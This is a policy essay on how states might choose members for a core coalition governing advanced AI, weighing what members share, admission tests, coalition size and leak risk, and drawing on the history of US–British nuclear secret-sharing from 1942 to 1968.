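# Who belongs in a core coalition for governing advanced AI, and how members are chosen

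## What a core coalition is and what its members would share

Governments that want to manage the risks of advanced AI together must decide which of them will do the most sensitive work. The question usually arises over a dangerous capability. Suppose officials in one country learn that a new AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that banks run on. Some allies could help defend against it because they have records of earlier attacks or engineers who can test the model. But no ally can help much without learning what the model does, and each ally that learns this is another place the knowledge could leak from, through theft, espionage or carelessness.

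*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate in Germany over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, against the country's financial system. In June 2026, the German National Security Council decided to create an institute to analyse such models. Most of these models belong to companies in other countries, so what the institute can examine before release will depend on people outside Germany.

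A core coalition is the inner group of states, and sometimes companies, that share the most sensitive work and take the main decisions. Other states may belong to an outer group with fewer rights, or remain outside altogether. One of the fullest proposals for a core coalition is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), an essay for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank. It called for a "coalition of the ready, willing, and able" to assess what hostile states and other enemies could do with the most advanced AI, and to prepare defences. It compared this work to vaccine research, where scientists have to handle, and sometimes develop, the pathogens they want to stop. Membership is hard to decide because the defensive work is itself dangerous, and including a careless partner could do more harm than leaving it out.

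### Five things members might share

"Sharing AI" can mean several things, and the right partners depend on which one is meant. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early breakdown of this kind, listing eight functions that international bodies might perform, from safety research to control over inputs such as chips, and grouping them under four types of institution. For the narrower question of who belongs in a core coalition, it helps to distinguish five things members might share: test results, access to models, model weights, control of chip supply, and rules for developers.

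Test results and threat findings range from harmless to very sensitive. A benchmark score reveals little, but a threat finding can come close to giving instructions. To show that a model could help someone build a weapon, testers may have to get that help from it, and their notes record how they did it. Zelikow and colleagues expect the work to go beyond commercial products, to models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm", so that defenders know what an enemy could build and how to spot the attempt. A useful member for this work has skilled testers, tight security and preferably something to contribute, such as secret intelligence on attackers. Few governments have all three. The resulting safety guidance can be shared much more widely, and Zelikow and colleagues want it to be.

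When members share access to a model, the developer usually keeps the model on computers it controls, and testers or users send requests to it over a network. The developer can monitor those requests and cut off anyone who abuses their access, which makes it easier to include an ally with modest security. Almost any government with hospitals or power stations to protect could use such access. The indispensable members are the company that runs the model and the government with authority over that company.

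Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's help, remove its safeguards and train it further. A government might want the weights so that it can combine a model with classified data it will not send to a company, or because it fears losing access to the model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that states without frontier models, the most capable models of their time, must either depend on American or Chinese systems or be weaker without them. They propose that mid-sized economies build a model jointly. But anyone who holds weights also has to protect them. Zelikow and colleagues cite researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who think the strictest level of protection is not achievable without significant government help.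 The need for such protection rules out many willing partners.

There is some evidence on how long secret model weights stay valuable. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. On this measure, a coalition that guards the weights of a closed model already available to the public protects a lead of months. The comparison leaves out models that developers have not released, where the lead may well be longer.

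States that coordinate control of chip supply mainly share an agreement to restrict who may buy advanced chips and the machines for making them. A single supplier outside the agreement can undo it, so members have to be chosen by their place in the supply chain, and a government that has never tested a model may be essential. Zelikow and colleagues would give this task to a separate and wider "AI Compute Suppliers' Group", while Ho and colleagues treat control of inputs as a form of international rulemaking, along with standard-setting and monitoring. The separate group looks like the better fit, since much of the hardware comes from places that have no leading model developer.

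Common rules for developers, such as a duty to test a model before release, involve few secrets and work better when more states adopt them. If one state with a capable developer stays out, that developer can sell its models across borders under looser rules, so even rivals should be included. Ho and colleagues name giving states a reason to take part as one of the key challenges for a body that sets such rules. China is the obvious example of a state that other governments might want to follow the rules but not have access to model weights.

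### Who holds what in late 2026

The United States and China host most of the frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and DeepSeek is the best known of the Chinese firms. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection by the research group Epoch AI, shows both countries far ahead of everyone else, but China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers elsewhere include Mistral in France, whose models Abecassis and colleagues placed below the frontier but comparable to it in 2025. Companies hold the models nearly everywhere, and industry produces over 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A government that offers to share a frontier model can therefore usually regulate the model but does not own it.

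Computing power, or compute, is skewed in the same way. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips had gone since 2022. About 72% of the computing power had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. Epoch AI's earlier count, for May 2025, put the American share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. That count covered large computing clusters and used a different method, so the two figures for China do not by themselves show a decline.

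The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues give 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" for the United States (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measure), 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 combined. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, found no major AI chip concentration publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. They also observe that all of Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, according to a count Liang (2026) reported in August in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

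These shares have limitations, but none large enough to change the order of the countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a dataset that covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and it notes that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since customers abroad can rent time on it. Ownership is a further complication, as Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes China's figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100 equivalents by then, roughly a third of China's total, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

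Chipmaking has the tightest choke points, which are supply-chain steps that only a few states or firms can perform. The table is based on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* and *AI Chip Components*, and TSMC's share of fabrication comes from a separate Epoch AI estimate.

| Step | Main firms | Home of the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (over 66% of AI computing capacity in use in late 2025), Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
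| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (about 90%) | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch the finest features | ASML (the only maker) | Netherlands |

Zelikow and colleagues list these places, along with Japan and Israel, as the ones that dominate AI hardware outside China. China's own supply chain is much smaller. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

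A firm can be based in one country and have its factories in another, which matters if a coalition admits members for what they supply. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the supply chain into 137 elements and recorded where 47 countries and territories take part. Swiss firms take part in nine elements, but only one of those takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements, while its firms take part in one. They stress that neither having the firms nor hosting the activity gives a government control by itself. Many governments may also not know what they have to bargain with, since about a third of the elements are not mentioned in any of the 117 policy documents they examined.

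Even fewer governments can test models. An AI safety institute, or AISI, is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its current name. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and by late 2024 the British and American institutes had begun to test models from leading companies before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries now have similar bodies. Several of them belong to an international network that began in November 2024. But a country with an institute may still lack models to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models, cannot legally compel companies to hand them over and relies on their goodwill.

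It also relies on Washington's. In September 2026 the White House asked for an American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relied on the Telegraph. Britain probably has the best claim of any ally to a place in a core coalition, but it lost early access for a time because of one government's request.

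### Tests for admission

An admission test is the condition a state or company must meet to join the coalition. Most proposals use one of five tests or a combination of them.

Under a values test, candidates must share the founders' political principles, most often democracy. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure, yet in their financial model the two most competitive countries for data centres are the United States and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. A strict test would exclude the UAE. Companies can also set a values test. The Frontier Model Forum, a private group of AI developers, requires its members to commit to safety.

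Zelikow and colleagues use "able" to refer to capability. They warn against simply extending the work to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because it grew out of wartime cooperation on intercepted signals, not skill with AI. They do credit the alliance with long practice in keeping secrets across borders. Choosing members by their control of a supply would produce a different list, with the Netherlands and South Korea near the top.

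Region is a simple condition to apply, but it indicates less about what a member brings. The European Union has ASML and Mistral, but only about 5% of the world's AI compute, according to the figures Abecassis and colleagues use. Statehood is the most open condition, since every state qualifies. But it excludes Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state and it has no seat at the United Nations.

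### Four decisions every coalition faces

Founders tend to set membership criteria that they already meet. Zelikow and colleagues would start from the partnership between the American and British institutes and expand it. The founders must then decide who admits later members: all existing members together, a majority, or whoever controls the scarce resource. A formal vote gives a member little influence if another member controls the models. If a treaty had given Britain an equal vote in September 2026, its testers would still have needed American companies to send them models.

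Under tiered membership, core members, associates and observers have different rights and duties. The five things that members might share are a natural basis for deciding what each tier receives. An associate might, for instance, use a model to find flaws in its own networks and receive safety guidance, without holding the weights or seeing the most sensitive threat findings.

The last decision is how a member leaves or loses its place, and the five things members would share differ most here. A developer can end access to a model within minutes. Suppliers can stop future shipments of chips, but chips already delivered will keep working. A state that withdraws from common rules can change its own law, and the others can respond by restricting its companies. A former member keeps any weights or threat findings it has already obtained, and expulsion may give it a reason to pass them on. The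 coalition therefore has to protect weights and findings almost entirely through its choice of whom to admit.

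## The case for few members and the case for many

A smaller group seems safer if admission is the main safeguard for model weights and threat findings, but a larger one has more money and skilled people and leaves fewer developers outside its rules. Economists and political scientists were studying this trade-off long before frontier models existed, mostly in relation to pollution, trade and military alliances. Their work doesn't identify an ideal number of members, because the answer depends on what the members are trying to do together.

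### Three kinds of joint effort

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, ask whether it helps to think of AI safety this way. The familiar problem with public goods is free riding, where each person relies on others to contribute.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the size of this problem depends on how individual efforts combine. Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up, so that the group gets the total, $\sum x_i$, where $x_i$ is the effort of member $i$. Under a best-shot rule, the group gets only the largest contribution, $\max x_i$, and under a weakest-link rule it gets only the smallest, $\min x_i$. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city.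 Total effort matters if the strength of a single wall depends on the work of all its builders, the weakest link matters if the enemy will attack wherever the wall is lowest, and the best shot matters if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

Defensive research is mostly a best-shot task. Once one team finds out how a model breaks into banking software and develops a repair, every member can use it, and the second-best team's report adds little. The coalition therefore needs excellent testers more than many testers. But nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed, so having more teams improves the odds. If each team has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 66% with three teams and 83% with five. Each additional team helps less than the one before, and adds little if all the teams use the same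 methods.

A dollar buys the same computing time whoever pays it, so how much a coalition can buy depends on its members' total contributions. More members could mean more money, but in Varian's model, when identical members each decide alone how much to give, the total stays the same however many join, because newcomers rely on those already paying. The amount worth spending still rises, because more members benefit from it. A coalition that wants money from a wide membership probably has to make payment a condition of entry.

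Guarding model weights is a weakest-link task because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the member with the worst security. Strong security at one member doesn't protect a copy held by another. Varian finds that when effort is harder for some members than for others, adding members makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. Each addition is another chance of including a member that finds security difficult. For weakest-link cases, Varian proposes a fixed standard of care, with anyone who falls below it liable for the failure. No court is likely to make a state pay for a leaked model, so a coalition would have to apply the standard before admitting members.

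Hirshleifer also found that free riding does less damage under a weakest-link rule and more under a best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this by having people choose their contributions one after another, and the results strongly agreed with the theory. The likely reason is that someone who slacks in a weakest-link task also lowers their own result, while in a best-shot task everyone can hope that somebody else will do the work. Defensive research needs only one excellent team, so it is the job members are most tempted to leave to others. An ally that expects the British and American institutes to test every model has little reason to train its own testers.

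Some tasks fall between these types. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described cases where every contribution counts but the smallest ones count most. Defending banks that do business with each other is probably like this, because each bank's repairs help but attackers may get furthest through the least protected bank.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose that each member has a 2% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all $n$ members keep the secret for a year is $0.98^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is $1-0.98^n$. This is 4% for 2 members, 18% for 10 and 38% for 24.

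The 2% is only an illustration, but under the same formula the risk also grows with time. A group of ten has an 18% risk over one year and a 64% risk over five, while a group of two takes five years to reach 18%. Because open-weight models soon catch up, the weights of a released model may need protection for only about six months, and the risk for ten members over that period is about 10%. Notes on how to get a model to help build a weapon could remain dangerous for much longer, so a coalition has more reason to share them with only a small group.

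In Varian's model, adding equally careful members does no harm, because reliability depends only on the least careful member. In the leak calculation, each added member raises the risk, because thieves can try every member and each has some chance of failing.

The calculation leaves out several practical factors, including how many people in each state have access to the secrets. Leaks come from individuals, as they did when scientists passed on secrets from the wartime atomic project. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, a state that gives access to 20 people has a risk of about 2%, and a state that gives it to 200 has a risk of about 18%. One state with 200 such people is then as risky as ten states with 20 each. A coalition could therefore admit another ally and still reduce its total risk if every member cut the number of people with access.

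Members also differ in security. Nine members with a 1% risk and one with a 10% risk have a combined risk of 18%, the same as ten members at 2%. Leaving out the 10% member halves the combined risk to 9%, while leaving out a 1% member only lowers it to 17%. Counting members can therefore be quite misleading if the founders know something about each candidate's security.

Finally, leaks from different members may not be independent. If all members store weights with the same software, an attacker who finds a flaw in it could steal the weights from several of them at once. If their testers all work at one secure site, adding a state adds people but not another copy of the weights.

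### Starting small and admitting others later

Many international organisations begin with few members and expand. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders can have a strategic reason to do this. In their model, members vote on a single rule that binds all of them, so the states that join first strongly affect how demanding the rule is.

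Suppose five states want a common rule on how strictly developers must test new models. On a scale up to 10, they prefer strictness levels of 10, 9, 5, 3 and 2. If all five vote by simple majority, they settle on 5, because three states would vote against anything stricter and three against anything looser. If the three states that prefer the strictest rules start alone, they settle on 9, their middle preference.

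Suppose the three founders now admit the other two states. The fourth state makes no difference, because a proposal to loosen the rule gets only two votes out of four. When the fifth state joins, the members that prefer 5, 3 and 2 have a majority, and the rule falls back to 5. The founders can prevent this by requiring more than a majority for any loosening. With a two-thirds requirement, those three members would need a fourth vote, which neither of the strict founders has reason to give them. The founders could also wait until the candidates' views have changed. If the last two states have come to prefer 8 and 7 by the time they join, a simple majority would settle on 8.

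Some later theory also suggests that a coalition can start with a few members and grow large over time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models such a coalition and finds a trade-off between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

The argument for starting with a small, strict group rather than a larger, looser one is much stronger for guarding weights than for setting common rules on developers. Suppose each state outside the group follows its own preference. With three members, the strictness of the rules in the five states is 9, 9, 9, 3 and 2. With five members, it is 5 in every state. If the danger comes from the least careful developer anywhere, the large group is better because it raises the minimum from 2 to 5. If the danger is the theft of weights that only members hold,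 the small group is better because the minimum among members is 9 instead of 5.

### Different duties for different members

The five states face this choice only because they must all follow the same rule. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the trade-off comes from assuming a single rule for all members, and that most treaties don't fit this assumption. If two states are willing to cut pollution a lot and a third is not, the third wants to keep polluting but doesn't want the other two to pollute more. A treaty that requires less of the third state, while holding the other two to their large cuts, can leave all three better off.

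In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a treaty that sets a separate limit for each member. In a numerical example with five states, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth would emit 2.

| State | No treaty | All five sign | Fifth state left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Three other willing states, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant fifth state | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
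| Total | 6 | 2.18 | 3.47 |

The three willing states cut pollution more when the treaty includes the reluctant state. The reluctant state's cut leaves them better off, so the proposer can ask more of them before they would refuse to sign. The proposer pollutes slightly more than it would in the smaller treaty, but total pollution is much lower.

The example assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty and sends everyone back to negotiate, which a real coalition could not count on. The fifth state signs because of this assumption, even though it would do better outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. Gilligan acknowledges the assumption as a limitation, since real treaties can usually enter into force without every relevant state. The example also doesn't involve secrets, so it leaves out the main drawback of adding a member to a group that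 shares AI model weights.

Gilligan's argument fits common rules for AI developers fairly well. A state with a frontier developer could require full testing before release, while a state without one could agree to report incidents. The argument fits the protection of model weights badly, because a member that guards its copy less well than the others endangers them all. Gilligan accepts that the trade-off is real where members must share one policy, as they do with a single currency, and a security standard for weights seems to be such a case. A coalition can still give members different benefits, as proposals for tiers among AI safety institutes would, and apply the strict standard only to members that hold weights.

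Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance would be for it. Separate agreements suit each state better but take much more work to negotiate. If every pair of states in a group of ten negotiated its own terms, they would need 45 agreements, and a group of 24 would need 276. Two or three standard tiers of terms would avoid most of this work.

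Other researchers also doubt that there is a general rule. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed dilemma is too simple, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off exists when a group of states makes its first trade agreement, because a large group has more varied preferences, but they expect it to be absent from later agreements. If the same holds for AI, having many members would reduce the depth of the founding agreement more than that of later ones.

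### When members should restrict entry

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) offer three conjectures about how states choose members. The first is that membership becomes more restrictive as the enforcement problem, members' incentive to cheat, becomes more severe. Cheating is harder to deal with in a large group, and punishing one cheater can force the honest members to suspend their cooperation with each other. In an AI coalition that shares model weights, the temptation to cheat would be strong because a member could secretly use the weights to help its own companies or spies, and the others would struggle to notice.

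Their second conjecture is that membership also becomes more restrictive when states are more uncertain about each other's preferences. A demanding entry condition helps because a state that intends to cheat is less likely to think it worth meeting. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of NATO, which requires candidates to meet political conditions and bring their armed forces up to an agreed level. An AI coalition could ask candidates to build a secure testing site and open it to inspection before they receive anything. A signed statement of shared values would reveal much less about a candidate's intentions because it takes very little effort to provide.

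By contrast, the third conjecture is that membership becomes more inclusive as the distribution problem, or disagreement among states about how to divide the gains and costs, becomes more severe. In a group of two, each state may worry mainly about whether the other gains more. Additional members weaken this rivalry and create more ways to compensate a loser. If controls on chipmaking machines reduce Dutch firms' sales, for instance, a larger group has more to offer the Netherlands in return.

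Koremenos and colleagues call these claims conjectures because they have not derived them formally. Each also assumes that everything else stays the same. This is a problem for AI because members may have both strong incentives to cheat and serious disagreements over money, and the conjectures do not establish which should take priority. They are more useful if a coalition applies them to each shared item separately, with restrictive membership for weights and wider membership for chip controls.

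### What a small group loses

A core coalition needs some legitimacy if it wants other states to adopt its safety guidance. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) defines legitimacy as a venue's "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority". It warns that if the international AI summits relied heavily on the network of AI safety institutes, China and other states outside the network might feel excluded and take less part. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives an example of such resentment when it criticises countries that use export controls and "technological blockades" and put their own security ahead of the common good. A core coalition would have to expect this criticism, although it is not neutral, because the paper's chapter on cooperation takes part of its title from a Chinese foreign policy slogan.

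Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. Narrow membership doesn't always stop rules from spreading. Ho and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members follow its standards because they think it is in their own interest. Safety guidance from a small AI group could spread in the same way if it clearly worked, but other states would be less willing to adopt rules that limit what their companies may build.

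Another argument for breadth is that a developer outside the rules can harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competitors racing to build very advanced AI, where a failure would ruin both. Suppose deployment costs 10, has a 90% chance of success, and would lose each side 100 if it failed. The leader will deploy once the prize is worth more than $(10+0.1\times100)/0.9$, or about 22. If it also counted the other side's loss, it would wait until the prize was worth about 33. So even a leader that carefully weighs its own risk deploys too early. Adding the leader's government to a coalition helps only if the coalition's rules bind the leader.

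A coalition may not need many states to cover the important developers. Gilligan notes that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the chemicals it limited. For frontier AI, the United States and China would together cover most developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a governing council that would begin with those two and stay small so that it could respond quickly. A coalition can therefore be small without admitting only like-minded states.

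Excluded states can also respond by competing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers how a rival that fears an American project might respond. The rival could accept American dominance, seek an agreement or threaten increasingly coercive action. If it thinks it can win, it could also race. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report on points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, favours coalitions over action by single countries or companies but rejects the framing of AI as a race between powers. A coalition whose declared purpose is to stay ahead of a rival would fit that advice poorly.

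Outsiders may also form their own group. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs of like-minded states, which stay small to remain cohesive, with broad coalitions built around access and development, which accept weaker common norms. The organisation itself is a broad coalition open to every state, so a state that a strict club turns away can join it instead.

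This is a problem for the plan to start small and expand. In 2023, Ho and colleagues accepted that small groups may need to deal with urgent risks first, but warned that governance clubs may find it harder to enlist other countries later. The five-state example shows one way this could happen. The state that prefers 5 can join the two strict founders and accept a rule of 9, or it can join the two loose states, where the middle preference is 3, which is closer to what it wants. To win it over, the strict founders would have to offer a rule below 7 or something else it values, such as access to a model.

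## Sharing nuclear secrets among allies, 1942 to 1968

For 25 years after 1942, American governments had to decide what to offer allies that wanted help with nuclear weapons, or at least a say in their use. Only the United States could give them either. American governments changed several times how much they would give Britain, Canada, France and West Germany, and officials left a good record of their reasons.

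### A partnership on American terms

British scientists were ahead of the Americans at first. In March 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235, and Britain started a project code-named Tube Alloys. By late 1942 the American project was much larger, and the United States had less to gain from sharing. That December President Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only information it could use during the war, even where this slowed the American work.

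Churchill pressed Roosevelt to reverse the decision, and the two leaders signed a secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. In the text, available in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two countries first promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945 to the bomb's use against Japan. Under the agreement, Britain also let the American president set the terms on which it could profit from atomic energy after the war, in return for American spending on the project.

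The agreement had different rules for different kinds of information. Members of a Combined Policy Committee in Washington could exchange everything with each other and their immediate advisers. Scientists could talk freely to colleagues in the other country who worked on the same part of the problem. The promise to share was weakest for the design and operation of large plants, which Britain would need to understand to make a bomb at home. The committee would approve those exchanges case by case.

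Canada did not sign, but it supplied uranium and hosted a laboratory in Montreal. The committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. A letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943) informed the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that Roosevelt had accepted Howe. Through Howe, Canada helped allocate materials and review the work, but its consent was not required to use the bomb. France got nothing, although several French scientists worked in Montreal. In July 1944 some of them privately told Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, about the bomb when he visited Ottawa.

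Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that full nuclear collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). Roosevelt died seven months later, and in June 1945 American officials could not find their copy. Few people in Washington knew about the 1943 Quebec Agreement either. Britain published it only in 1954, as the command paper number in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) indicates. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the law that ended the partnership, told Churchill in 1952 that Congress would not have passed it if members had seen the Quebec Agreement. McMahon may have been exaggerating to please a guest, but members who did not know about the agreement could not take it into account when they voted.

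### Britain loses its place

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, but they turned out to mean different things by it. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Britain wanted help with reactors to make plutonium. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise.

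American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They thought a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where it could upset talks on international control of atomic energy. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, answered that Britain had given up its own wartime work to join the common project. He complained that the Americans cooperated much more willingly over raw materials, where they gained most, than in areas where Britain would gain.

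In August 1946, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* prohibited exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also set penalties for disclosing "restricted data", which covered weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for power. The death penalty was possible only if the offender intended to injure the United States and a jury recommended it. A scientist who passed data to Britain to help an ally faced up to 20 years in prison. Congress debated the bill just as the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union.

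Britain still had uranium. Under a July 1946 arrangement, it split new ore equally with the United States. British stocks soon grew far beyond British needs, while the American programme ran short. By the end of 1947, Britain had about 1,900 tons of ore from the Belgian Congo in storage in Lancashire. Washington reopened talks in November 1947, and nearly all the aims Arneson lists concern ore.

The resulting deal of January 1948 gave the United States the Congo's uranium output for two years and a claim on the British stockpile. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right of consent over the bomb's use, and the president lost his say over Britain's commercial use of atomic energy. Britain also received information exchanges in nine areas, such as health and safety and the detection of distant explosions, but none covered weapon design. Control of scarce uranium had led the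 Americans to resume negotiations, but it did not restore Britain's wartime standing in the partnership.

In 1949 American officials offered to make atomic bombs available to Britain if it cut back its own programme. The offer would have given Britain weapons well before its target date of 1952, but Britain refused to depend on another country for something so important. It then suggested a compromise in which it would limit its programme in return for American bombs. Opposition in Washington was already strong, and the proposal failed soon after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, for espionage in February 1950. An amendment, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951), later allowed some restricted data to be shared with other nations under conditions, but Britain designed its first bomb without American help and exploded it off Western Australia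 on 3 October 1952.

### What changed American minds

Britain's atomic test did not restore the partnership. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw little that Britain could offer.

The executive branch was more willing to share than Congress. A paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* gives reasons for telling allies more: they could plan their own defence, they would keep helping with uranium, and they might stand with the United States in a crisis, which would give it more freedom to use atomic weapons. President Eisenhower thought the 1946 Act was a terrible law, and a 1954 revision allowed more exchange of military information. But when his administration offered Britain submarine reactor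 technology in 1956, the Joint Committee objected, partly over British security standards, and Eisenhower withdrew the offer.

Two events in late 1957 strengthened the case for sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. On 8 November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States also wanted to base missiles in Britain. Congress now had less reason to worry about British security, since withholding secrets from Britain protected little that the Soviet Union lacked, and Britain had something to trade. Scientists and officials on both sides of the Atlantic who had known each other since the war also argued for cooperation.

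In July 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon design data, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in nuclear weapons. The Joint Committee explained that a few test explosions would not meet this standard. Only Britain qualified, and it signed an agreement with the United States the day after the law changed. According to ICAAD's *Mutual Defense and NATO*, within a year the United States made narrower agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey.

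At the first meetings, in August 1958, the Americans described nine weapon designs and the British seven. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, noted with satisfaction in his diary that the Americans had expected to do all the giving. The American Atomic Energy Commission reported to Congress that some British advances would be useful. John Corner, a British weapons scientist, estimated that Britain gained two years of knowledge. Britain also saved money, since a British bomb with a warhead based on an American design cost £500,000, compared with £1.2 million for the earlier version. Britain soon depended on the United States for much of its nuclear force, and the two governments extended the agreement indefinitely in 2024.

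This strict capability test was awkward because an ally could get help with nuclear weapons only after showing that it could make them without help. Members of Congress pointedly asked whether the change would encourage other countries to build bombs, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that favouring Britain would complicate relations with other allies.

### France and West Germany

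France was the obvious case, and Eisenhower had tried to give it a reason not to build its own bomb. In December 1957, on the eve of a NATO summit, he urged the French premier, Félix Gaillard, to accept American missiles and warheads (The Harvard Crimson, *Ike Urges European Acceptance Of U.S. Missiles and Warheads*, 1957). Under the system NATO adopted, allied forces had aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but the warheads stayed in a stockpile under American custody. *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* (1960) describes this arrangement as a way to have the weapons ready for the whole alliance.

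Gaillard decided early in 1958 to build and test a bomb anyway, according to ICAAD's *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. De Gaulle returned to power that June and kept the plan. He also refused to have American nuclear weapons in France unless the French had primary control of them. France exploded its first bomb on 13 February 1960, in the Sahara.

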